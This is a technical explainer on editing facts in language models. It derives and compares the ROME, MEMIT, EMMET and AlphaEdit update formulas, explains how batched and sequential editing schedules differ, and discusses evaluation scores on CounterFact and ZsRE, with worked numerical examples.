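# Batched and sequential editing of facts in language models

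## What a fact edit is, and three ways to schedule many of them

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong, and others go out of date, but retraining a large model for every correction costs far too much. An editor, which is cheaper, takes a list of corrections and produces a model that gives the new answers and, ideally, behaves as before on everything else.

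ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), EMMET (a relative of ROME that can write many facts at once) and AlphaEdit are well-known editors that change a model's weights directly. They all use a method called locate-then-edit, which finds the layers where the model recalls a fact and then computes a change to the weight matrices in those layers. This works very well for one fact. With thousands of facts, the user also has to choose a schedule. All the facts can go into a single update, each fact can get its own update, or the facts can go in batch after batch. The schedule affects the resulting model, and published experiments disagree about which one is best.

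### A fact as subject, relation and object

An editing method requires facts in a fixed form. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

Their dataset CounterFact consists of such swaps. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) prints one record in full, about the American football player Percy Snow. The relation is the position he plays, the true object is "linebacker" and the new object is "goaltender". The prompt is "Percy Snow, the", and after a successful edit "goaltender" should be a more likely continuation than "linebacker". The new fact is deliberately false because the model is then unlikely to have learned it before the edit.

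A triple states a fact in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The MEMIT paper also excludes conflicts from the list, so the same subject and relation cannot appear with two different objects. A joint update cannot satisfy two conflicting requests, whereas in a series the later request can overwrite the earlier one.

### The layer as a store of keys and values

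A transformer, the architecture behind these models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and an MLP, or feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. The MLP uses one weight matrix to expand the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and then uses a second weight matrix, W, to return the result to the original size. Locate-then-edit methods change W.

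They treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea that goes back to 1972. The vector entering W is a *key*, k, and the vector leaving it is a *value*, v. A matrix stores a set of pairs if

$$W k_i \approx v_i \quad \text{for every pair } i.$$

ROME and MEMIT both treat an edit this way. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), their objectives differ mainly in how strictly they enforce a new pair. ROME requires an exact match, while MEMIT uses a least-squares fit.

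Such a store holds all its pairs in the same numbers, not in separate slots, so if an editor adds a matrix Δ to W, the output for *every* key k shifts by Δk. An edit preserves another fact only to the extent that Δk is small for that fact's key. It can therefore damage facts it was not meant to change, including those written by earlier edits.

The evidence for looking in these layers comes from an experiment that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single internal states to their clean values and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. At that position, restoring MLP outputs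 recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Tracing, the "locate" half of the recipe, does not always pick out the best layers to edit, according to later work noted by Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* They instead tried every layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B and chose layer 1 (counting from 0), which is far from the middle of the 32-layer model.

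### Where the key and the value come from

To compute the key, the editor feeds the model short texts that end with the subject, records the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and averages over the texts. Putting random words in front of the subject makes the average work better across contexts. Without them, ROME's overall editing score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Because the texts end at the subject, the key doesn't depend on the relation, so two facts about Percy Snow have the same key. Subjects of a similar kind tend to have similar keys, so an edit to one is most likely to damage facts about the others.

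The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector stands for "plays as a goaltender". The editor has to search for it. ROME freezes the weights, replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a free vector z, and improves z by gradient descent on a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) + D_{KL}\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

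Here P_z is the model with z in place, o\* is the new object, p is the prompt and the x_j are random prefixes. The first part rewards a high probability for the new object. The second penalises any shift in how the model completes p′, a prompt of the form "Percy Snow is a", so that the edit changes his position without changing what sort of thing he is. No more than 20 steps are needed.

MEMIT's search is similar, but it edits several layers (layers 3 through 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). It searches for a change to the token's vector at the last of these layers, taking 25 steps on GPT-J and capping the change at three quarters of the vector's original length. It then edits each layer to produce a share of that change.

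The search leaves the weights unchanged and produces a key, a wanted value and a *residual*, which is the difference between the wanted value and W's current output for that key. The weight update has to eliminate the residual while keeping the outputs for other keys approximately the same. Since there is no list of the keys a model already uses, the editor collects a large sample from ordinary text (ROME uses 100,000 from Wikipedia) and summarises these *preserved keys* in a matrix C₀.

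### Three schedules

*Batch size* is the number of facts written in one weight update. *Batched editing* writes the whole list of facts in one joint update. *Sequential editing* writes one fact per update, and each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. *Sequential-batched editing* also builds each update on the previous one, but writes several facts at a time.

Yoon and colleagues use a budget of 4,096 facts, which makes the options easy to compare.

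| Facts per update | Number of updates | Updates after the first | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,095 | sequential |
| 16 | 256 | 255 | sequential-batched |
| 64 | 64 | 63 | sequential-batched |
| 256 | 16 | 15 | sequential-batched |
| 1,024 | 4 | 3 | sequential-batched |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 | batched |

Every row of the table covers the same facts, but the rows differ in how many facts are written per update and how many updates follow the earliest edits. Large batches and many later updates can both do harm, and moving down the table reduces one while increasing the other. The comparison would mean little if the total number of facts also varied, because one update of 4,096 facts writes more than one update of 16.

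The editing method only partly determines the schedule. ROME writes one fact per update, so editing thousands of facts with it requires sequential updates. MEMIT is designed to write many facts jointly, but it can also write them one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tests it this way on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact facts. Results for MEMIT are therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

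### Tests that leave accumulation out

Many published scores come from tests that use none of these schedules. The experimenter edits one fact, tests the model, discards the edited copy and starts again from a fresh one. Yoon and colleagues call these singular edits. In their test of 1,000 singular edits on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and ROME had nearly identical overall scores, 94.10 and 94.15. Each edited copy held only one of the 1,000 edits, so these scores don't measure the effect of accumulating edits.

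Measured accuracy also depends on when the edits are tested. In *LEMoE*, Wang and Li (2024) wrote 1,000 facts into Llama-2-7B in 100 batches of 10. They used an adaptor that adds small extra networks beside the model's own. This design differs from ROME's, but the measurement problem is the same. When they tested each batch right after writing it, accuracy was 100% almost every time. When they tested only after writing all the batches, overall accuracy was about 60%, and some of the earliest edits scored close to zero.

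### The same words for different schedules

The names vary from paper to paper. Wang and Li call a series of batches "lifelong editing" or "sequential batch editing", and use "sequential editing" only when each batch contains one fact.

"Batch editing" is easier to misread. Most researchers use it to mean one joint update. *DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an appendix for updates "applied sequentially to the same model", which is nearly the opposite, but elsewhere uses it in the ordinary sense, for MEMIT's simultaneous updates. In the paper's full title, "sequential editing" means that the editor works through one long answer window by window, within a single edit. With any result on "batch" or "sequential" editing, it is safer to check how many facts each update wrote and whether the model went back to its original weights between updates.

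### Datasets and scores

CounterFact holds 21,919 records. Besides the edit itself, a typical record has two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the *old* object is true. For Percy Snow, these are other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. For the Eiffel Tower, whose old object is Paris, they might include the Louvre. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours because their keys should lie close to the edited subject's key.

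ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older question-answering dataset. The ROME and MEMIT experiments each use 10,000 of its records. Its edits insert correct facts, and its check for side effects uses a randomly chosen unrelated fact. This is an easier test, and the ROME paper warns that the side-effect check is not a sensitive measure of damage.

On CounterFact the usual scores are three percentages:

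- The efficacy score (ES) is the share of edits for which the new object is likelier than the old one on the edit's own prompt.
- The paraphrase score (PS) is the same share on the rewordings.
- The neighbourhood score (NS) is the share of neighbour prompts on which the true object is still likelier than the new one.

The composite score S is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS}$$

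A harmonic mean is low if any one of its components is low. In the ROME paper, plain fine-tuning on single facts gave GPT-J an efficacy score of 100.0 and a paraphrase score of 96.6, but a neighbourhood score of only 10.3, because the model now gave the new answer for nearly every subject. The ordinary average of these scores is 69, but the composite score, their harmonic mean, is 25.5, only slightly above the unedited model's 23.6. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 83.0, so an editor should be compared with a score in the eighties rather than 100.

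These scores measure single answers and can miss broader damage. After Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 facts for the MEMIT paper, efficacy was 99.4, but a measure of variety in the model's free text fell from 622.4 to 293.9, which they describe as complete generation failure. Many researchers therefore also test *general ability*, the edited model's performance on unrelated tasks such as sentiment classification or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

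Definitions of success also differ. Under the CounterFact rule, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Suppose that after "Percy Snow, the" the model gives the new object, "goaltender", 2%, the old object, "linebacker", 1%, and "former" 30%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would most likely write "former". It fails under a stricter rule that requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. ZsRE scores normally follow the stricter rule, as do Wang and Li. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, apply a version that checks only the first token of the new answer.

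The two scoring rules can give very different results, as the MEMIT paper's tests of ROME after 10,000 sequential edits on GPT-J show. On CounterFact, where the new object only has to be more likely than the old one, ROME scored 50.2 for efficacy, 50.4 for paraphrases and 50.2 for neighbours. Random guessing would score about the same, yet the composite of 50.3 is more than twice the unedited model's 22.4. On ZsRE, which uses the top-answer rule, the composite was 2.6. The datasets also differ, so scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a model that scores near 50 on CounterFact after many sequential edits may well no longer work.

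## How one update writes many facts

A weight update has two aims, to write the new values and to protect the preserved keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, by Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, combines these aims in a *preservation-memorization objective* and derives ROME, MEMIT and EMMET from it. Each method has a closed form, so once the editor has the keys and values, a few matrix operations give the new weights.

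### The shared objective

The columns of K₀ are the preserved keys, the columns of K are the keys of the n facts in the batch, and the columns of V are their target values. W₀ is the matrix before the update, and Δ is the change to it. The residuals form the matrix R = V − W₀K, with one column per fact.

The preservation half of the objective is the total squared shift in the outputs for the preserved keys:

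$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 = \|\Delta K_0\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta C_0 \Delta^\top\right), \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$$

The last form (tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix) contains C₀ but not the keys. An editor can therefore sample its keys once, compute C₀ and discard the sample. C₀ has one row and one column for each component of a key, however large the sample was. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 components (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*).

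The memorization term is the squared error on the new facts, ‖ΔK − R‖². ROME and EMMET require this error to be zero and minimise the preservation term under that constraint. MEMIT minimises the sum of the two terms.

### Exact updates: ROME and EMMET

ROME handles one fact, with key k and residual r. It looks for the Δ with the smallest preservation cost among all those that satisfy Δk = r. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector Λ, and it gives ΔC₀ = Λkᵀ. Solving for Δ and substituting the result into the constraint fixes Λ:

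$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{r\,k^\top C_0^{-1}}{k^\top C_0^{-1}k}$$

The row vector kᵀC₀⁻¹ measures how much an incoming key resembles k, and C₀⁻¹ plays down the directions that are common in ordinary text. The column r is what the update adds to the output. For any other key k′, the output shifts by

$$\Delta k' = r \cdot \frac{k^\top C_0^{-1}k'}{k^\top C_0^{-1}k}$$

If k′ equals k, the fraction is 1 and the edit applies in full. If the fraction is 0.6 for a neighbouring subject, that subject receives 60% of a change meant for another subject. No Δ that satisfies the constraint has a lower preservation error, but this error is summed over the whole sample, so an individual neighbour can still be badly affected.

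EMMET extends this to n facts by imposing one constraint per fact, so there is one multiplier per fact as well. The same steps lead to

$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}} = R\,G^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}, \qquad G = K^\top C_0^{-1}K$$

With a single fact, G is the number in ROME's denominator, and the formula reduces to ROME's. With n facts, G is an n-by-n matrix whose entries measure how much each pair of keys overlaps. Its inverse corrects for those overlaps. Without this correction, the update for each fact would also change the outputs for similar keys, and none of the outputs would be right.

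The correction works only if G has an inverse, which requires the edited keys to be linearly independent, meaning no key is a weighted sum of the others. So one exact update can't contain more facts than a key has components (14,336 for Llama-3-8B). The correction can fail with far fewer facts, since two facts about one subject share a key.

Nearly dependent keys also cause problems. Gupta and colleagues found that G was often ill-conditioned: its largest eigenvalue was many times its smallest, so small rounding errors in the inputs became large errors in the inverse. They therefore added a constant α = 0.1 to every diagonal entry of G before inverting it. This makes the calculation stable, but the update no longer satisfies the constraints exactly.

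Some of their tests could not have been exact in any case. They edited up to 10,000 facts at once in models that included GPT-2 XL, where a key has only 6,400 components. Ten thousand keys in 6,400 dimensions are always linearly dependent, so G has no inverse there without the added constant.

### Least squares: MEMIT

MEMIT replaces the constraints with a penalty and minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta C_0\Delta^\top\right) + \|\Delta K - R\|^2$$

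where λ sets the weight on preservation. At the minimum the derivative with respect to Δ is zero, so λΔC₀ + (ΔK − R)Kᵀ = 0. Collecting the terms in Δ gives

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\,K^\top\left(\lambda C_0 + KK^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Meng and colleagues derived this formula slightly differently in the MEMIT paper. They assumed that pretraining had left W₀ as the best least-squares fit to some unknown set of stored keys and values. They then took the condition for the best fit to the old and new pairs together and subtracted the condition for the old pairs alone, which cancels the unknown stored values. The objective of Gupta and colleagues gives the same answer without the assumption about pretraining, because it is designed to preserve W₀'s current outputs, whatever they are.

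The matrix that MEMIT inverts has the same size for one fact as for 10,000, and λC₀ keeps it invertible even if some of the edited keys are identical. MEMIT can therefore compute an update for any batch. However, the update generally leaves some error on every fact, because allowing a very small error lowers the preservation penalty by more than it raises the error term.

Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical λ, with C₀ computed as an average over the sampled keys. The preserved knowledge then has the weight of 15,000 average keys in the objective, while each new fact has the weight of one. At this λ, a batch of 16 new facts has little weight relative to the preserved knowledge, while a batch of 4,096 has a substantial one. Enlarging the batch at a fixed λ therefore shifts the balance away from preservation, so a comparison of batch sizes at one λ mixes the effect of this shift with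 the effect of batch size itself.

Yoon and colleagues varied λ on Llama-3-8B at a batch size of 1,024:

| λ | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 |

As λ increases from 50,000, neighbouring facts are better preserved but the edits stop working, as the formula predicts. More surprisingly, efficacy rises when λ goes from 10,000 to 50,000. A larger λ can only increase the total squared error on the edited keys, so the gain must come from something outside the objective. The measured variety of the generated text also rose at this step, from 537 to 611, which suggests that λ = 10,000 had damaged the model enough to make the edits themselves less effective.

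The sweep also contains two probable errors. The scores at λ = 1 and λ = 10 are identical to those from the test in which each copy of the model held a single edit, so the table above omits both settings. Yoon and colleagues also say they chose λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is not in the sweep. They most likely meant 5 × 10⁴, which has the best composite score of the remaining settings.

### How MEMIT turns into EMMET

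The two formulas look different because MEMIT inverts a matrix the size of a key and EMMET inverts one with a row per fact. A short identity connects them. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

$$K^\top C_0^{-1}\left(KK^\top + \lambda C_0\right) = \left(G + \lambda I\right)K^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix. Moving the two bracketed matrices to the opposite sides as inverses turns MEMIT's update into

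$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\left(G + \lambda I\right)^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}$$

This is EMMET's formula with λ added to G's diagonal. Liu and colleagues use the identity to prove the limit. They weight the new facts and the preserved keys separately. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and λ is the preservation weight divided by the weight on new facts. As the weight on new facts grows, λ shrinks towards zero and, if G is invertible, MEMIT's update tends to EMMET's. They also take the opposite limit, which leads to the projection that AlphaEdit uses.

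For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by s/(s + λ), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k is the number in ROME's denominator. If C₀ is an average, the mean of s over the sampled keys is exactly the number of key components, which is 14,336 in Llama-3-8B. With λ = 15,000, a fact with a typical key would therefore receive 14,336/(14,336 + 15,000), or about 49%, of its intended change. A key that is unusual compared with those in ordinary text has a larger s, so its fact receives more of the change. If s is ten times as large, the fact receives 91%.

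In practice the shortfall on single facts seems to be small. Gupta and colleagues confined ROME and MEMIT to the same layer and tested 1,000 separate edits on each of three models. ROME and MEMIT had composite scores of 89.6 and 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 each on GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Llama-2-7B. ROME had a visible advantage only on Llama-2-7B, mostly on rewordings (96.7 against 91.7).

EMMET's exact update and MEMIT's least-squares update scored almost identically at batch sizes up to 10,000. With batches of 256 facts, they also degraded Llama-2-7B to a similar extent on four language-understanding tasks. Gupta and colleagues had expected exactness to matter more in batches, because an exact update might do less harm if the least-squares compromise was what damaged edited models. They suggest that matching the value exactly at a key gains little because the key is an average over several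 contexts and only approximates what the model will meet in use.

That may be right, but the identity gives a simpler explanation. EMMET with α on the diagonal of G is the same as MEMIT with λ = α, so the tests compared two settings of one family of editors rather than an exact editor with an approximate one.

Their tuning results fit this reading. Both methods reached the same peak, but EMMET needed a larger preservation weight, which they attributed to its stricter constraint. In a strictly exact update, though, the preservation weight has no effect, because multiplying C₀ by any constant leaves Δ unchanged. With α in place, EMMET at weight λ equals MEMIT at weight αλ. If they applied the weight to C₀ in both methods, EMMET should need ten times MEMIT's weight at α = 0.1. This comparison doesn't test whether a strictly exact batch update would do more or less damage.

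### Two facts worked by hand

In a small example, the keys have two components and the output has one, so W is a row of two numbers. The initial weights W₀ are zero, C₀ is the identity matrix and λ = 1. The keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. The wanted value is 1 for both facts, and because W₀ is zero, the residuals are also 1.

MEMIT needs two ingredients:

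$$RK^\top = (1.6,\ 0.8), \qquad \lambda C_0 + KK^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the row by the inverse of the matrix gives W = (0.615, 0.308). The output for k₁ is 0.615, and the output for k₂ is 0.6 × 0.615 + 0.8 × 0.308, which is also 0.615. Both outputs fall short of 1 by the same amount.

For EMMET, the overlap table and its inverse are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5625 & -0.9375 \\ -0.9375 & 1.5625 \end{pmatrix}$$

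so RG⁻¹ = (0.625, 0.625), and multiplying by Kᵀ gives W = (1, 0.5). The outputs are 1 for k₁ and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for k₂, exactly as required.

Changing λ moves the MEMIT solution along a line towards EMMET's. When C₀ is the identity matrix, the preservation term is the sum of the squared weights.

| λ | Weights | Output for each fact | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.138, 0.069) | 0.138 | 0.02 |
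| 1 | (0.615, 0.308) | 0.615 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | (0.941, 0.471) | 0.941 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.994, 0.497) | 0.994 | 1.23 |
| 0 (EMMET) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 |

The row for 0.1 is also what EMMET produces with α = 0.1.

At λ = 1, MEMIT would bring either fact on its own to only 0.5. The overlap helps in this example because the keys are similar and the values agree, so writing one fact also moves the other toward its target. If the second fact's value were −1 instead, the overlap would hurt. EMMET would still hit both targets, with weights (1, −2), but the preservation cost would rise from 1.25 to 5. MEMIT at λ = 1 would produce outputs of only 0.286 and −0.286.

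When the keys are closer together, with an overlap of 0.99, EMMET's penalty for the conflicting pair rises to 200, while MEMIT's outputs shrink to about 0.01 and −0.01. An exact update makes a very large change to separate two similar subjects, while a least-squares update mostly fails to separate them. Larger batches are more likely to contain such pairs, and neither formula handles them well.

### Spreading the change over several layers

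So far there has been one matrix, but the standard version of MEMIT edits several layers, from the lowest to the highest. It starts from the vector z that its search found for each fact at the top edited layer, L. At each layer l in turn, the editor

1. runs the model and measures the gap between z and the current vector h at layer L;
2. divides the gap by L − l + 1, the number of layers still to edit, and uses the result as the residual for layer l;
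3. computes the keys at layer l and applies the closed form to that layer's matrix.

The editor has to run the model again for each layer because an edit to one layer changes the inputs to all the layers above it. On GPT-J, which has six edited layers, the first edit is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and the last all that is left. If every edit had exactly the intended effect, each layer would contribute one sixth.

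Least-squares updates fall short of their targets, so the later layers have to make up what the earlier ones missed. If every layer delivered half of its share of the remaining gap and the changes passed unaltered to layer L, a single layer would close 50% of the gap and six layers would close 77%. This is a good reason to use several layers for large batches, where a heavy preservation term keeps one matrix from making the full change.

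Gupta and colleagues nevertheless treat spreading an update over several layers as a separate algorithm. The preservation-memorization objective applies to a single matrix, and the division of the gap among layers happens outside it. ROME and EMMET updates can be spread in the same way, and MEMIT can also be used on just one layer. Before their paper, researchers had compared ROME on one layer with MEMIT on several, so differences in the results could equally have come from the number of layers.

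In their tests with MEMIT, editing a single layer worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL, 256 on Llama-2-7B and 4,096 on GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, editing several layers worked better on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but not on Llama-2-7B. A finding that large batches fail may therefore depend on how many layers the experimenter edited; Yoon and colleagues, for instance, edited only one.

A weakness of the spreading rule is that it computes a direction at layer L and uses it at every earlier layer, although the layers in between transform whatever passes through them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined when this can work in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*. To a first approximation, a small change δ at layer l becomes Jδ at layer L, where J is a matrix that depends on the layers in between. The change still points in the intended direction only if δ is an eigenvector of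 J with a positive eigenvalue, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

A weaker condition, that Jδ and δ point broadly the same way, is enough for some progress. Liu and colleagues measured this with 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.72 for changes made at layer 7, 0.54 at layer 6, 0.41 at layer 5 and 0.34 at layer 4. Changes at the early layers therefore push towards the target, but much of their effect is at right angles to δ.

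Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested the shares one layer at a time. Without changing the weights, they replaced a layer's output with the value that spreading assigns to it and recorded how much the probability of the new object rose. The rise was close to 1 at the last edited layer, but at the first it was below 0.1 on all three models they tried. Part of that drop is expected, since the first layer receives only a fifth or a sixth of the residual and isn't meant to complete the edit alone. More tellingly, the farther a layer was from the last one, the less its spread value pointed in the direction of the layer's best value, which they found by a separate search.

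Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that spreading causes in the weights, and they argue that this bound grows with the distance between layers and with batch size. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the error itself grows. To reduce the error, they edit only the first and last layers of the range and search for a separate target at each. Liu and colleagues instead search once, at the first layer, and run the model forward from there to get the targets for the other layers.

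Either way, the closed forms guarantee only that each matrix is the best one for its keys and residuals. In a multi-layer edit, those keys and residuals depend on the edits to lower layers, so the closed forms don't guarantee that the matrices are the best combination across layers.

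## Why a series of updates ends at different weights, and how to make it match

The closed forms for ROME, MEMIT and EMMET give the best single update from a given starting matrix. Applying them in a series generally produces different final weights from one joint update on the same facts, and the two-fact example worked by hand above shows why.

Their keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both wanted values are 1, W₀ is zero, C₀ is the identity matrix and λ = 1.

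### The two facts in sequence

With these settings, a MEMIT update for one fact adds half the residual times the key. The first fact has a residual of 1, so the weights become (0.5, 0). This also raises the output for k₂ to 0.3, which reduces the second fact's residual to 0.7. The second update adds 0.35 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.21, 0.28), so the series ends at (0.71, 0.28).

ROME writes the whole residual each time. The first update gives weights of (1, 0), which produce 0.6 for k₂ and leave a residual of 0.4. The second update adds (0.24, 0.32), which brings the second fact's output to exactly 1 but also raises the first fact's output from 1 to 1.24. This happens because k₁ overlaps with k₂ and ROME's formula has no term that preserves earlier edits.

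| Editor and schedule | Final weights | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, joint | (0.615, 0.308) | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.47 |
| MEMIT, in sequence | (0.71, 0.28) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| EMMET, joint | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| ROME, in sequence | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 | 1.64 |

The order matters too. If MEMIT writes the second fact first, it ends at (0.65, 0.40). A joint update has no order.

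### Where the extra drift comes from

Each step's preservation term measures only the shift that step causes from the current weights. In the MEMIT series, the term is 0.25 for the first step and 0.12 for the second, a total of 0.37. Measured from the original weights, the term for both steps together is 0.58. The extra 0.21, which no step's objective includes, arises because the two steps point partly in the same direction, so the squared length of their sum exceeds the sum of their squared lengths.

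The formulas therefore suggest that a series can write its facts more strongly and drift further than one joint update, because each step treats the drift so far as part of the state to preserve. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Repeating the same fact illustrates the stronger writing. Each single MEMIT update writes a fixed share of the residual, one half in this example. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar share for AlphaEdit. Three successive MEMIT updates bring the output to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 of the requested change, while a joint update that lists the fact three times reaches only 0.75.

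A series of updates can also end closer to the original model than a joint update does. If the second fact's target is −1 instead of 1, sequential ROME ends at (0.04, −1.28), with a preservation cost of 1.64, compared with 5 for EMMET's exact joint update. The series ends closer in this case only because it nearly erases the first edit, whose output falls from 1 to 0.04.

Experiments on real models are consistent with this. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) found that continued editing with locate-then-edit methods makes the norm of the edited matrix (its overall size) grow disproportionately, so the edited layers contribute far more to the model's output than before.

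*The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the starting point of the preservation term more directly, using AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit multiplies each update by a projection matrix P, which removes the directions that the preserved keys mostly occupy, so their outputs should hardly change. It also protects the keys of earlier edits. When Wang and colleagues removed that protection and fitted each update only to the latest facts, Llama-3 answered a prompt about the scholar Karl Lachmann with a string of brackets and place names. This suggests that the projection alone does not keep the edited model stable.

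They then restored the terms that AlphaEdit drops because it assumes the projection makes them zero. These terms compare the preserved outputs with the *original* ones. The edited model scored 0.548 on MMLU with these terms, against 0.562 before editing, but without them it scored 0.014 on MMLU and zero on the five other language tasks. The projection makes each update's effect on the preserved keys small but not exactly zero, and the neglected error is the sum of these effects over all past updates.

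This supports the inference about drift, although the restored version had an easy task. An objective that refers to the original outputs and includes only the latest facts pulls the weights towards the values they would have if a fresh model were edited with those facts alone. In the two-fact example, the same objective without the projection or AlphaEdit's extra regularisation ends at (0.3, 0.4), as though the editor had never written the first fact.

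### Three kinds of sequential rule

Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, sort sequential editors by how they treat earlier edits. For MEMIT with one fact per step, the three main rules are:

$$\text{history-agnostic:}\quad W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^\top\left(\lambda C_0 + k_t k_t^\top\right)^{-1}$$

$$\text{history-regularised:}\quad W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^\top\Big(\lambda C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

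$$\text{batch-equivalent:}\quad W_t = W_{t-1} + \left(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t\right) k_t^\top\Big(\lambda C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

A history-agnostic editor repeats the ordinary single update and does not protect earlier edits. A history-regularised editor, such as AlphaEdit, adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix that it inverts, which penalises changes to their outputs. A batch-equivalent editor also adds those keys, but it computes every target v from the original model and subtracts the current weights' output for the new key.

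Other methods, including RECT and PRUNE, take an update from one of these rules and then trim it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc regularisation.

### Recovering the joint update one fact at a time

The batch-equivalent rule comes from writing the joint solution as a pair of running sums. For the first j facts, let

$$A_j = \lambda C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_i k_i^\top, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_i k_i^\top, \qquad r_i = v_i - W_0 k_i$$

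The joint MEMIT update is then Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹. A new fact with key k and residual r adds kkᵀ to A and rkᵀ to B. Since Bⱼ equals ΔⱼAⱼ, and Aⱼ is Aⱼ₊₁ − kkᵀ, the new B can be written in terms of the new A:

$$B_{j+1} = \Delta_j A_{j+1} + \left(r - \Delta_j k\right)k^\top$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Aⱼ₊₁ gives

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \left(r - \Delta_j k\right)k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The bracket is the part of the residual that earlier edits haven't already supplied. Statisticians know this procedure as recursive least squares.

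Liu and colleagues reach the same rule by a longer route, through the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity, which expresses the inverse after a new key in terms of the inverse before it:

$$A_{j+1}^{-1} = A_j^{-1} - \frac{A_j^{-1}k\,k^\top A_j^{-1}}{1 + k^\top A_j^{-1}k}$$

The identity also lets the editor invert a full matrix only once, at the start, and then correct that inverse with a few multiplications. For each edited layer, the editor stores the original weights and one inverse, which together take about 1 GB in Llama-3-8B, however many facts it writes.

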